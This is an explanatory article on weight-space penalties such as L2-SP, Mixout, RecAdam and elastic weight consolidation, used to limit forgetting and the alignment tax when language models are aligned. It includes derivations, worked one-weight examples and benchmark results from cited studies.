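# Weight-space penalties that keep aligned language models close to their pretrained weights

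## What does it mean to anchor a language model to its earlier weights?

A weight-space penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows as the weights move away from a fixed set of earlier weights, called the anchor. It is meant to let the network learn a new task without losing old ones. In work on language models, the new task is often alignment, which means training a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The old tasks are whatever the model could already do, such as translation or reading comprehension. The simplest penalties penalize changes to all weights equally, while elastic weight consolidation and related methods penalize changes to some weights more than others.

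### How a language model gets its weights

A language model is a large function. Its input is a text, cut into word-pieces called tokens, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. Between the two stand the weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, which researchers write together as one long list θ. Training needs a measure of how badly the model does, the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact followed: 0.69 if that probability was one half, 0.11 if it was nine tenths. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A gradient step moves all the weights a small way in the opposite direction:

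θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and training repeats the step many thousands of times on successive batches of text.

Pretraining applies this recipe to an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. It gives a model most of its knowledge but does not make it an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, an executive order and a note on the calendar of 2009. The next stage, instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT), keeps the next-token loss but changes the data to example requests paired with good answers.

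Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses people's rankings of several answers to the same prompt. Usually a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings by giving each answer a single score, the reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of three common forms of RLHF. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of answers that did better than expected, with a limit on how far one update can go. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the instruction-tuned model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's.

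Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a cruder method. The developer generates several answers to each prompt, keeps the highest-reward answer for each, and fine-tunes the model on those answers, then repeats the process with the new model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the starting model.

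Training no longer ends with RLHF. As Lambert describes, developers now also run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each added stage can cause the model to lose some of what it learned earlier.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the alignment tax

A gradient step lowers the loss on the current batch without taking earlier data into account. Since all of a model's skills share the same weights, a change that helps with the new batch can make the model worse at something else. The resulting loss of performance on earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small networks in 1989. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) remark in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that it should surprise nobody, because the guarantees of gradient training cover only the current data.

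*Retaining by Doing* (2025) observes that language models typically lose some performance after post-training but keep most of what they knew. "Catastrophic forgetting" is therefore too strong a term for most of them. When the loss comes from alignment training, it is called the alignment tax.

The classic report of the tax is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 with instruction tuning and PPO to make InstructGPT. On the main measure, labeler preference, the largest InstructGPT's outputs beat GPT-3's 85% of the time. But with plain PPO, the largest model, which has 175 billion weights, fell from 38.9 to 24.2 on French-to-English translation (in BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation) and from 64.3 to 43.7 on SQuADv2, a reading test. Mixing pretraining text back into the PPO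 updates raised these scores to 34.3 and 59.9, with little change in what labelers preferred. Beyond the benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues were concerned that a high tax gives developers an incentive to keep using unaligned models.

The alignment tax still appears in recent models. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from further training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference data. The model's alignment score rose from 61.6 to 65.4, but its average over five benchmarks of general skill fell from 76.9 to 71.5. Its score fell by less than three points on general knowledge, nearly nine on grade-school mathematics, and about ten on a test of following precise instructions.

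Even per-benchmark averages can hide forgetting, because if a model forgets one president and learns another, its average doesn't change. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the questions that each model answered correctly before further training and wrongly after it, across almost 30 combinations of model and training type. They also corrected for lucky guesses, since a model that guesses independently before and after training on two-option questions will appear, on average, to have "forgotten" a quarter of them. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was worst in culture and factual knowledge and smaller in larger models, and it produced sizeable gains in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues caution that a wrong answer after training may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only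 that the same prompt no longer brings it out. This caution applies to nearly every figure in the field.

### The penalty and the choice of anchor

Anchoring puts the past back into the loss. In its general form,

L_total(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ0)

Here L_new is the loss of the new training (in RLHF, the reward with its sign reversed), θ0 is the anchor, D measures the distance between the current weights and the anchor, and λ is the penalty strength. Training usually starts at θ0, where the penalty is zero. As the new loss moves the weights away, the penalty pulls them back harder, and they tend to settle where the two forces balance. The penalty has no effect when λ = 0, while a very large λ hardly lets the weights move, so the model keeps its old skills but learns almost nothing new.

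The plain version of this needs no old data, only a saved copy of the old weights, which helps when the pretraining text is secret or too large to reuse. It relies on the assumption that a model whose weights are close to θ0 will also behave like the model at θ0, since D compares only weights and does not directly measure any skill.

The earlier weights can be those of the raw pretrained model or those of the model after instruction tuning. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two. They started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a raw pretrained model whose weights they call θ_pre. Instruction tuning on chatbot conversations produced θ0, and RLHF then produced the final θ. Their penalties pull the weights toward θ0, and their alignment tax is the drop in performance from θ0 to θ.

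Other researchers measure the alignment tax from a different baseline. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with GPT-3, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also defines the tax as the drop in performance from the pretrained model. In *SAVeR²* (2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues train reasoning models to be safe and compare each one with the reasoning model just before safety training. They count only losses, so the tax is zero if reasoning improves. The "alignment tax" reported for the same model can therefore be a different quantity in different papers.

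The InstructGPT results show how large the difference can be. These are scores for the 175-billion-weight model, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 (pretrained) | After instruction tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |

On DROP, about four fifths of the loss occurred before PPO began. A penalty toward the instruction-tuned weights could have saved at most the last 2.7 points, because it can't restore what was already lost during instruction tuning. On translation the proportions are reversed, so the same penalty could have acted on most of the loss. The split is approximate because Ouyang and colleagues started their PPO runs from a slightly different instruction-tuned model than the one in the middle column.

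On DROP, with a few worked examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. Much of the apparent loss of skill in the table was probably a change in how the model responds to questions without examples.

Anchoring to the pretrained model pulls the model back toward the kind of text it produced before instruction tuning, as in the Jeb Bush example, because the penalty applies to every change that instruction tuning made, including the useful ones. In the Llama experiment, the largest drop was in following precise instructions. That skill comes largely from instruction tuning, so only an anchor to the weights after that stage could protect it.

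There is a little direct evidence on changing the anchor, though it comes from a penalty on outputs rather than weights. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they used GPT-3 instead of the instruction-tuned model as the reference for their KL penalty.

Neither anchor protects what a model learns after its weights move away from θ0. Shen and colleagues found that the changing data generated by a single reinforcement-learning run can cause forgetting even when the set of prompts stays fixed. They collected successful answers from such runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model on them. In all six settings, copies that saw the answers in their original order lost more of the gains they made during training than copies that saw them shuffled. A penalty toward θ0 contains no information about those gains and, if anything, pulls the weights away from them.

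### Other ways of staying close

Distance penalties have four main alternatives. An output penalty penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities, usually measured by KL divergence, rather than changes in its weights. Replay mixes old training data, or text that the old model generated, into the new training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Model averaging trains the model without constraints and then takes a weighted mean of the original and final weights, (1−α)θ0 + αθ, with no further training.

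In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on general text and then on mathematics. The model forgot least when they penalised the KL divergence on old text or on text it had generated itself. In the same test, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

### How to read a trade-off curve

Each of these methods has a dial, whether λ, α or the share of old data, and turning it toward safety for the old skills usually costs some of the new one. The fair way to judge a method is to try several settings and plot the results, with reward on one axis and old skill on the other. An invented example will do. Suppose that a model before alignment has a reward of 0 and an old-skill score of 80, and that two methods, each at five settings, give these results:

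| Setting | Method A: reward | Method A: old skill | Method B: reward | Method B: old skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Weak | 9 | 65 | 9 | 69 |
| Medium | 7 | 70 | 7 | 75 |
| Strong | 4 | 75 | 4 | 78 |
| Very strong | 1 | 78 | 1 | 79 |

If method A is a penalty, each row comes from one complete training run with one value of λ and gives one point on the plot. Joining the five points gives A's trade-off curve. B's curve lies above A's because, at the same reward, B keeps at least as much old skill, and more once the methods are applied at any strength above zero. The example uses matching rewards only to make the comparison easy. With real results, a reader has to compare the curves between the points.

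Reporting only A at "strong" and B at "weak" would make A look like the gentler method because of the difference in settings. A keeps 75 points of old skill and B only 69, but A's reward is 4, less than half of B's. When B's penalty is increased until its reward is also 4, B keeps 78 points.

A run is on the Pareto front if no other run, from either method, beats it on one axis without doing worse on the other. Here the front consists of B's five points, the first of which A shares. Real curves often cross, and then the better method depends on how much reward the developer requires.

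Published results can have the same problem. Sun and colleagues list one result per method for a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, which averaged 65.5 on general skills before safety training. After training with TARS, an existing safety method, the model averaged 63.5 on general skills and 73.0 on safety. After PPO, it averaged 62.1 and 83.5. TARS therefore preserved slightly more general skill, while PPO scored much higher on safety. PPO might have matched TARS on both measures if it had been stopped earlier, but one result per method is not enough to tell.

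Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty on their smallest model to 100 times its default strength. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover. When they instead varied the weight on replayed pretraining text, they found values that restored both scores and reduced the reward only slightly. Within the range they tried, then, the KL penalty's failure was not due to a poor choice of coefficient.

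## How does a plain distance penalty work?

The simplest penalty adds up the squared changes in all the weights:

L_total(θ) = L(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ0‖²

Here L is the loss of the new training, and ‖θ − θ0‖² is the sum, over all weights, of the squared difference between the current value and the anchor's. Researchers often call this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Its gradient is

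∇L_total(θ) = ∇L(θ) + λ(θ − θ0)

so a gradient step becomes

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) − ηλ(θ − θ0)

The last term moves every weight back toward its anchor by a fraction ηλ of its displacement. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 1, each step undoes 1% of the displacement, so a weight that has moved by 0.5 goes back by 0.005, and one that has moved by 0.002 goes back by 0.00002. If the gradient of the new loss were zero, the displacement would halve about every 69 steps. The gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel where ∇L(θ) = −λ(θ − θ0).

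### Weight decay pulls toward zero

Ordinary weight decay uses the same formula with zero in place of θ0. This makes sense for a network that starts from small random weights, since it discourages large weights that merely fit noise. But a pretrained network's weights hold what it has learned, and weight decay pulls them away from that. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) therefore argued in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* that fine-tuning should use the starting weights as the reference point.

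In language models, ordinary weight decay probably does little harm at the usual settings. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a million, or about 1% over 10,000 steps. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that tuning the decay strength during fine-tuning had a minimal and noisy effect on the loss. The case for a distance penalty therefore has to rest more on the benefits of pulling weights toward their pretrained values than on avoiding the harm of pulling them toward zero.

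With LoRA, ordinary weight decay has nearly the same effect as a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. When the weights that LoRA adds contribute nothing, the model is exactly the pretrained one. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) points out that decay on the added weights therefore already pulls the model toward its pretrained weights, without storing a second copy of them. The match is only approximate because LoRA builds each change as a product of two small matrices and the decay acts on each matrix separately.

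### The penalty as a prior belief

The same formula follows from Bayes' rule. Let L be the negative log-probability of the new data given the weights. Suppose that, before seeing these data, one believes that each weight lies near its anchor, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread of variance σ². The negative logarithm of that bell curve is (θ − θ0)²/2σ² plus a constant, so the most probable weights after seeing the data are those that minimize

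L(θ) + (1/2σ²) ‖θ − θ0‖²

This is the L2 objective with λ = 1/σ². A large λ corresponds to a confident belief that good weights for the new task lie close to the old ones, while weight decay corresponds to a belief that they lie close to zero. Most training code averages the loss over the N examples instead of summing it. In that case λ = 1/(Nσ²), so the same belief corresponds to a smaller λ as the dataset grows.

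The belief gives every weight the same spread and treats all weights as independent, which is convenient but unrealistic for a real network. In RLHF, this interpretation is only an analogy, because L is a negated reward rather than a log-probability.

### An example with one weight

Suppose that a model has one weight, with its anchor at 0, and that the new loss is ½b(θ − 1)². This loss is lowest at θ = 1, and b is its curvature, which sets how fast the loss rises on either side. Adding the penalty (λ/2)θ² and setting the derivative to zero gives b(θ − 1) + λθ = 0, so

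θ = b/(b + λ)

With λ = 1, the outcome depends heavily on b:

| Curvature b | Where the weight settles | Share of the possible improvement in the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 17% |

A plain distance penalty barely restrains weights that matter a lot to the new task and almost freezes those that matter little. This is an efficient way to stay near the pretrained weights, because moving a weight with low curvature would do little to reduce the new task's loss.

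However, this calculation does not take the old skills into account. Suppose that the loss on the old tasks is ½aθ², with a = 100 for the high-curvature weight and a = 0 for the other. Moving the high-curvature weight to 0.91 then raises the old loss by about 41, while restricting the other weight does nothing for the old tasks. If the two values of a were swapped, the same penalty would keep the rise in the old loss to about 0.4. The plain penalty therefore protects old skills well only when they depend on weights that the new task hardly needs. Elastic weight consolidation addresses this by penalizing changes to each weight according to its estimated importance for the old data.

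Li and colleagues extend the calculation to many weights. If the new loss is quadratic, then along each principal direction of curvature the solution lies a fraction b/(b + λ) of the way from the anchor to the new optimum, where b is the curvature in that direction. They call their assumptions highly simplifying, and the loss of a deep network is at best roughly quadratic near a minimum.

A short training run has a similar effect even without a penalty. With a learning rate of 0.01, 100 plain gradient steps from the anchor move the high-curvature weight almost to 1 but the low-curvature weight only to 0.10. Brief fine-tuning from θ0 therefore already anchors the weights to some extent, and adding an explicit penalty may make little difference.

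### The L1 version

An L1 penalty, λ Σ|θ_i − θ0_i|, adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares. It pulls a displaced weight back with the same strength λ however small the displacement, whereas the L2 pull shrinks to zero as the weight nears its anchor. A weight therefore leaves its anchor under L1 only if the slope of the new loss there is steeper than λ, while any nonzero slope is enough under L2.

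In the one-weight example, the slope at the anchor has size b. Under an L1 penalty with λ = 1, the weight with b = 10 settles at 1 − λ/b = 0.9, close to its earlier value, but the weight with b = 0.1 stays at exactly 0. Many weights in a large network have small slopes, so an L1 penalty should leave many of them unchanged. Li and colleagues place the L1 penalty between the L2 penalty and the common practice of freezing whole layers, but with L1, training determines which weights stay fixed.

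In practice, plain gradient steps prevent this. If ηλ = 0.01 and a weight sits 0.001 above its anchor, the constant pull moves it to 0.009 below, and the next step moves it back, so the weight jitters around the anchor. A "proximal" step fixes this by moving each weight toward its anchor by ηλ and stopping at the anchor if it gets there. When Li and colleagues tried a related algorithm, it gave substandard results, presumably because it lacked momentum, the running average of past gradients that ordinary training uses. They instead used a smoothed L1 penalty, which was still somewhat unstable and in one setting gave lower accuracy than plain weight decay. Their poor L1 results may therefore be due as much to the optimizer as to the penalty.

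### Why Adam changes the pull

Developers rarely train language models with the plain gradient step. Most use a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and takes the step

θ ← θ − η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division evens out the step sizes, so that weights with small gradients also make progress.

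If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient by each weight's typical gradient size, as it does for the rest of the loss. If two weights are both displaced by 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the penalty contributes a gradient of 0.001 to each. Adam turns this into a pull of 0.001η on a weight whose typical gradient is 1, but 0.1η on a weight whose typical gradient is 0.01, a hundredfold difference for the same displacement. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved for ordinary weight decay that a penalty in the loss is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly under plain gradient descent, but that no choice of coefficient makes the two equivalent under an optimizer like Adam.

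Their remedy was to take the decay out of the loss and apply it to the weights as a separate operation. The result, AdamW, is now the standard reference optimizer for language models, according to the survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026). The same change works for an anchor:

θ ← θ − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλ(θ − θ0)

Each step pulls every weight back toward its pretrained value by the same fraction of its displacement. AdamW's built-in weight decay pulls toward zero, so a developer who wants to pull toward the pretrained weights θ0 instead has to add a line of code and keep a copy of θ0 in memory. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, that copy takes 14 gigabytes.

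The decoupled pull returns all weights toward their anchors at the same rate, but it does not quite minimize the original L2 objective. When the penalty is in the loss, Adam scales the new task's push and the penalty's pull alike, so they still balance at the same point, although a finite run may stop far from it. In the decoupled version, Adam scales only the push. Loshchilov and Hutter analyzed a simplified optimizer with a fixed scaling factor s for each weight and found that decoupled decay in this setting acts like a penalty whose strength on each weight is proportional to s. The same algebra holds for a pull toward an anchor, and the one-weight solution becomes b/(b + λs). Because s reflects the size of past gradients on the new data, the decoupled pull is relatively stronger on the weights that the new task pushes hardest.

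### An example from alignment

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, used a decoupled pull in alignment training. They gave a language model with 551 million weights an extra output, a "direct preference head", that scores the model's own answers so that a user can generate several and keep the best. Learning good scores also required changing the model's existing weights, which risked damaging its ability to write. They therefore added "prior regularization", which moves the weights toward those of the instruction-tuned model, θ0, before each optimizer step. Each move is ηλ times the displacement from θ0, with λ = 0.5. They warn that decay toward zero can contribute to catastrophic forgetting at this stage.

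The pull was extremely weak. The learning rate peaked at 0.000003, so each step undid at most 1.5 millionths of the displacement. Over all 23,040 steps, with the specified decay in learning rate, the pull would have shrunk a displacement present at the start of training by about 2%. The training also used a form of DPO that limits drift in the model's output probabilities, and there was no comparison run without the pull. The model's average on seven commonsense tests rose from 53.0 to 57.1 during alignment, but the alignment data included examples from those tests, so the gain is weak evidence of retention.

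The calculation also shows why λ values from different papers are hard to compare. The total effect of a decoupled pull depends on λ times the sum of the learning rates over the run, so the same λ can be negligible in one run and dominant in another.

### L2-SP, Mixout and RecAdam

Penalizing distance from pretrained weights predates deep learning. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) traces the method to work by Chelba and Acero in 2004, on a model that restores capital letters to text, and by Daumé in 2007.

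Li and colleagues made this penalty, called L2-SP, a standard baseline for deep networks. They fine-tuned an image classifier trained on ImageNet (objects) or Places 365 (scenes) on smaller sets of images, with 30 to 100 training examples per class. The new task needed a new final layer, which had no pretrained weights to stay close to, so they applied ordinary weight decay to that layer and L2-SP to the rest. They also tried a version that multiplies each weight's squared change by that weight's Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. To measure forgetting, they put the original final layer back and tested the network on its old task. The table shows accuracy on the new task, averaged over five runs, and the percentage points of accuracy lost on the old one.

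| New task | New accuracy: weight decay | New accuracy: L2-SP | New accuracy: Fisher version | Old accuracy lost: weight decay | Old accuracy lost: L2-SP | Old accuracy lost: Fisher version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 30 per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
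| Objects, 60 per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

L2-SP did better than weight decay on both the old and new tasks, and added less than 1% to the computation of a training step. Staying close to the old weights also helped with the new task because the new data were scarce. In alignment training, there may be a trade-off between preserving old abilities and learning the new task.

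The Fisher version kept about half a point more accuracy on the old task in each case, and its accuracy on the new task was the same or slightly lower. Li and colleagues recommended the simpler penalty because they cared about the new task. They tuned the penalty strength for that task and reported one setting per method, so the table doesn't show how the two penalties compare across the full range of trade-offs between old and new accuracy.

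Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, brought the idea to BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights. Fine-tuning it on small datasets sometimes failed completely and left the model no better than chance. Mixout picks neurons at random at each training step, each with probability p, and temporarily swaps their outgoing weights for the pretrained values. It rescales the result so that the average weight stays the same. The model has to work with any such mixture, which penalizes solutions far from the anchor. For a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic), they proved that the average loss under Mixout is at least

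L(θ) + (mp/2(1−p)) ‖θ − θ0‖²

where m is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. The strength of the pull thus depends on the loss itself. In the one-weight example the bound is exact, with m = b, and the weight settles at 1 − p for any b. Mixout would hold both weights back by the same proportion, unlike the L2 penalty, which nearly freezes one and frees the other.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 20 times on each of four small language tasks. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, the standard recipe scored 38.8 on average. A plain penalty on distance from the pretrained weights averaged between 35.4 and 48.1 across four strengths, and Mixout at p = 0.8 averaged 57.9. Most of the gain came from avoiding failed runs. Seven of the 20 standard runs ended at chance level, compared with six with the weakest plain penalty and one with Mixout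 at p = 0.7. The best single run on CoLA, at 65.6, used the weakest plain penalty. On SST-2, a much larger dataset, Mixout combined with the plain penalty scored 93.5, against 93.4 for the standard recipe.

None of these scores measures how well a model keeps its old skills. Lee and colleagues tested that only in a small network that learned one set of handwritten digits and then another. Mixout kept the network's weights closer to the anchor than the usual method did, but accuracy on the first set still fell from 99% to about 72%.

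Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, wanted a substitute for the pretraining loss that needs no pretraining data. They approximated that loss by a quadratic bowl around the pretrained weights. Finding the bowl's shape would require the old data, so they assumed that it is equally steep for every weight, which turns it into the plain L2 penalty. Their optimizer, RecAdam, applies the pull separately from Adam's scaling and changes its weight over time:

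θ ← θ − [w(t) × Adam step + (1 − w(t)) × γ(θ − θ0)]

γ is the penalty strength, and w(t) rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve. The formula leaves out the learning-rate schedule. The pull toward the pretrained weights dominates at the start and is almost gone by the end. Surprisingly, the best results came from starting with random weights and letting the pull bring the model to its pretrained values.

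RecAdam raised the average of the median scores on eight language-understanding tasks, with five runs per task, from 83.2 to 84.3 for BERT-base and from 89.5 to 90.2 for the larger ALBERT-xxlarge. For BERT-base, the gain was 1.7 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples and 0.4 on the rest. Some of the gain may come from extra tuning, since Chen and colleagues picked the best of 20 schedules for the penalty. They measured forgetting only as distance from the pretrained weights, so their results don't show whether RecAdam preserved any particular skill.

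### Later tests of the uniform pull

Tian and colleagues varied the strength of a decoupled L2-SP penalty on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They fine-tuned it to classify clip art, then tested it on photographs, sketches, quick drawings and paintings of the same kinds of objects.

| λ | Distance from anchor | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
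| 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |

The penalty reduced the distance from the pretrained weights by more than 40%, as designed, but did not make the model more robust on the other styles. Stronger penalties lowered performance on all styles. Performance on the other styles is an imperfect measure of how well the model keeps its old skills, because classifying those styles also depends on what the model learns from the clip art.

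An alternative, selective projection decay, pulls a layer toward its anchor only when moving that layer further away in the same direction would raise the loss on the new task, so the pull does little harm to the new task. With a distance of 0.34, the same as in the second row of the table, this method scored 80.7 on clip art and 45.3 on the other styles.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far weights need to move for a new task. In LoRA fine-tuning of the language model RoBERTa on CoLA, raising the regularization strength from 0 to 10 reduced the distance to the starting weights from 0.96 to 0.35, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. Accuracy fell to 75% only at a strength of 50, when the distance was 0.28. This fits the one-weight example, in which limiting movement in low-curvature directions does little harm to performance on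 the new task.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tested the selective pull on an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs, then measured its average score on eight general benchmarks and its ability to follow instructions about a translation, such as to make it formal or shorter. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the general average from 66.8 to 55.8 and the instruction score from 71.1 to 32.3. With the selective pull, the scores were 60.2 and 53.3, and translation quality was almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation scored higher on the general benchmarks, at 65.1, but only 35.3 on instruction following. Scholz and colleagues did not test the uniform L2 pull, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from applying the pull selectively.

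## How does elastic weight consolidation decide which weights to protect?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) sets each weight's penalty according to how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions on old data, which the developer estimates before the new training starts. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method at DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compared the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more. They expected this to work because a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well on a new task, so at least one of them is probably close to the old weights.

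### From Bayes' rule to a weighted penalty

The plain L2 penalty corresponds to a prior belief that every weight lies within the same distance of its anchor. EWC derives the prior from the old data instead. If the old and new data are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = log p(D_new | θ) + log p(θ | D_old) + constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the new loss. The second is the posterior, the belief about the weights after training on the old data, and it now serves as the prior for the new data. It contains all the information the old data provide about the weights, so a developer who knew it exactly would no longer need the old data.

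Nobody can compute this posterior for a large network. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centered on θ0, which statisticians call a Laplace approximation. With δ = θ − θ0 for the change in the weights,

−log p(θ | D_old) ≈ constant + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes its curvature, and δᵀHδ is short for the sum of H_ij δ_i δ_j over all pairs of weights. The term linear in δ is zero if θ0 minimizes the old loss, because the gradient is zero there.

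The next step replaces H with the Fisher information F. Its entry for weights i and j is the average of

[∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i] × [∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_j]

at θ0, over old inputs x and over outputs y that the model itself generates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons for the swap. F matches the curvature of the loss near a minimum, it requires only first derivatives, and it never yields negative curvature, so the penalty can't reward a weight for moving away. The match with curvature also requires the model's probabilities to agree with the data.

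F still has one entry for every pair of weights, which for a model with 8 billion weights means 64 billion billion entries. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, F_i = F_ii, and so treats the weights as independent. The final objective is

L_total(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ0_i)²

where the sum runs over all weights i and F_i is the Fisher information of weight i. If every F_i equals 1, this is the plain L2 penalty.

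In principle, the derivation also determines λ. F is an average over the old examples, while the posterior depends on their total. If the new loss is also an average, λ should equal the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 15 million, λ would be one million. In practice, researchers tune λ, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did.

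Applying the earlier one-weight example to two separate weights shows the effect of the weighting. The first weight matters to both tasks (new-task curvature b = 10, old-task curvature a = 100), and the second matters only to the new task (b = 0.1, a = 0). With F equal to a, each weight settles at b/(b + λa) under EWC. The table uses λ = 1 for both penalties.

| Weight | Settles at: plain L2 | Settles at: EWC | Rise in old loss: plain L2 | Rise in old loss: EWC |
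|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters to both tasks | 0.91 | 0.09 | 41 | 0.4 |
| Matters only to the new task | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A plain penalty with λ = 100 would protect the first weight equally well, but it would hold the second at 0.001. EWC doesn't remove the conflict over the first weight, where the new task gets only 17% of its possible improvement.

### The first tests

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, then trained them again on the same images with the pixels shuffled into a new fixed order. With plain training, the networks quickly forgot the first task. An L2 penalty slowed the forgetting but kept them from learning the second task properly, while EWC let them learn the second without forgetting the first. Kirkpatrick and colleagues plotted only one setting of each penalty, not a trade-off curve. In a replication with the same title,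 Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that networks trained with EWC forget much less than those with plain training on shuffled and rotated digits, though they learn new tasks slightly less well.

The advantage over L2 was much smaller in the photograph experiments of Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, where Fisher weighting preserved only about half a point more accuracy on the old task. Shuffled digits may suit EWC unusually well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that heavily shuffled tasks rely on different weights in the network's early layers, which leaves many weights free for the new task. Alignment is probably more like the photograph experiments, since answering a request and translating a sentence draw on much of the same knowledge of language.

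"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also tested EWC in reinforcement learning, with an agent that played ten Atari games in turn. Each game's score was capped at 1, the human level, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games, though it did not match ten separately trained agents.

### The link to KL divergence

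The same penalty follows from asking how much the model's outputs change. Suppose that a developer wants to limit the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities on some set of inputs. For a small change δ in the weights, the divergence has a term proportional to δ and a term quadratic in δ. The first is zero: probabilities always sum to one, so the slopes of log p average out to zero when the outputs come from the old model. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) shows that the second derivative of the divergence at the old weights is exactly F, which gives

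KL(old ‖ new) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) defines Fisher information by this expansion. EWC therefore approximates a penalty on changes in the model's outputs on the data used to estimate F, ignoring F's off-diagonal terms. Penalizing output changes directly requires running the model on those data throughout training, whereas EWC uses them only once, before training begins.

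This justification does not require θ0 to minimize any loss, so it is safer than the Bayesian one for a language model, which is rarely at a minimum of the loss on whatever old text the developer has. It also holds in RLHF, where the Bayesian reading is only an analogy.

The KL penalty in RLHF has the same quadratic form near θ0 as the EWC penalty, but it compares the current model with the model at θ0 on the current model's answers to the training prompts. EWC with F estimated on French text would instead protect predictions on French text, even if no French appeared during alignment.

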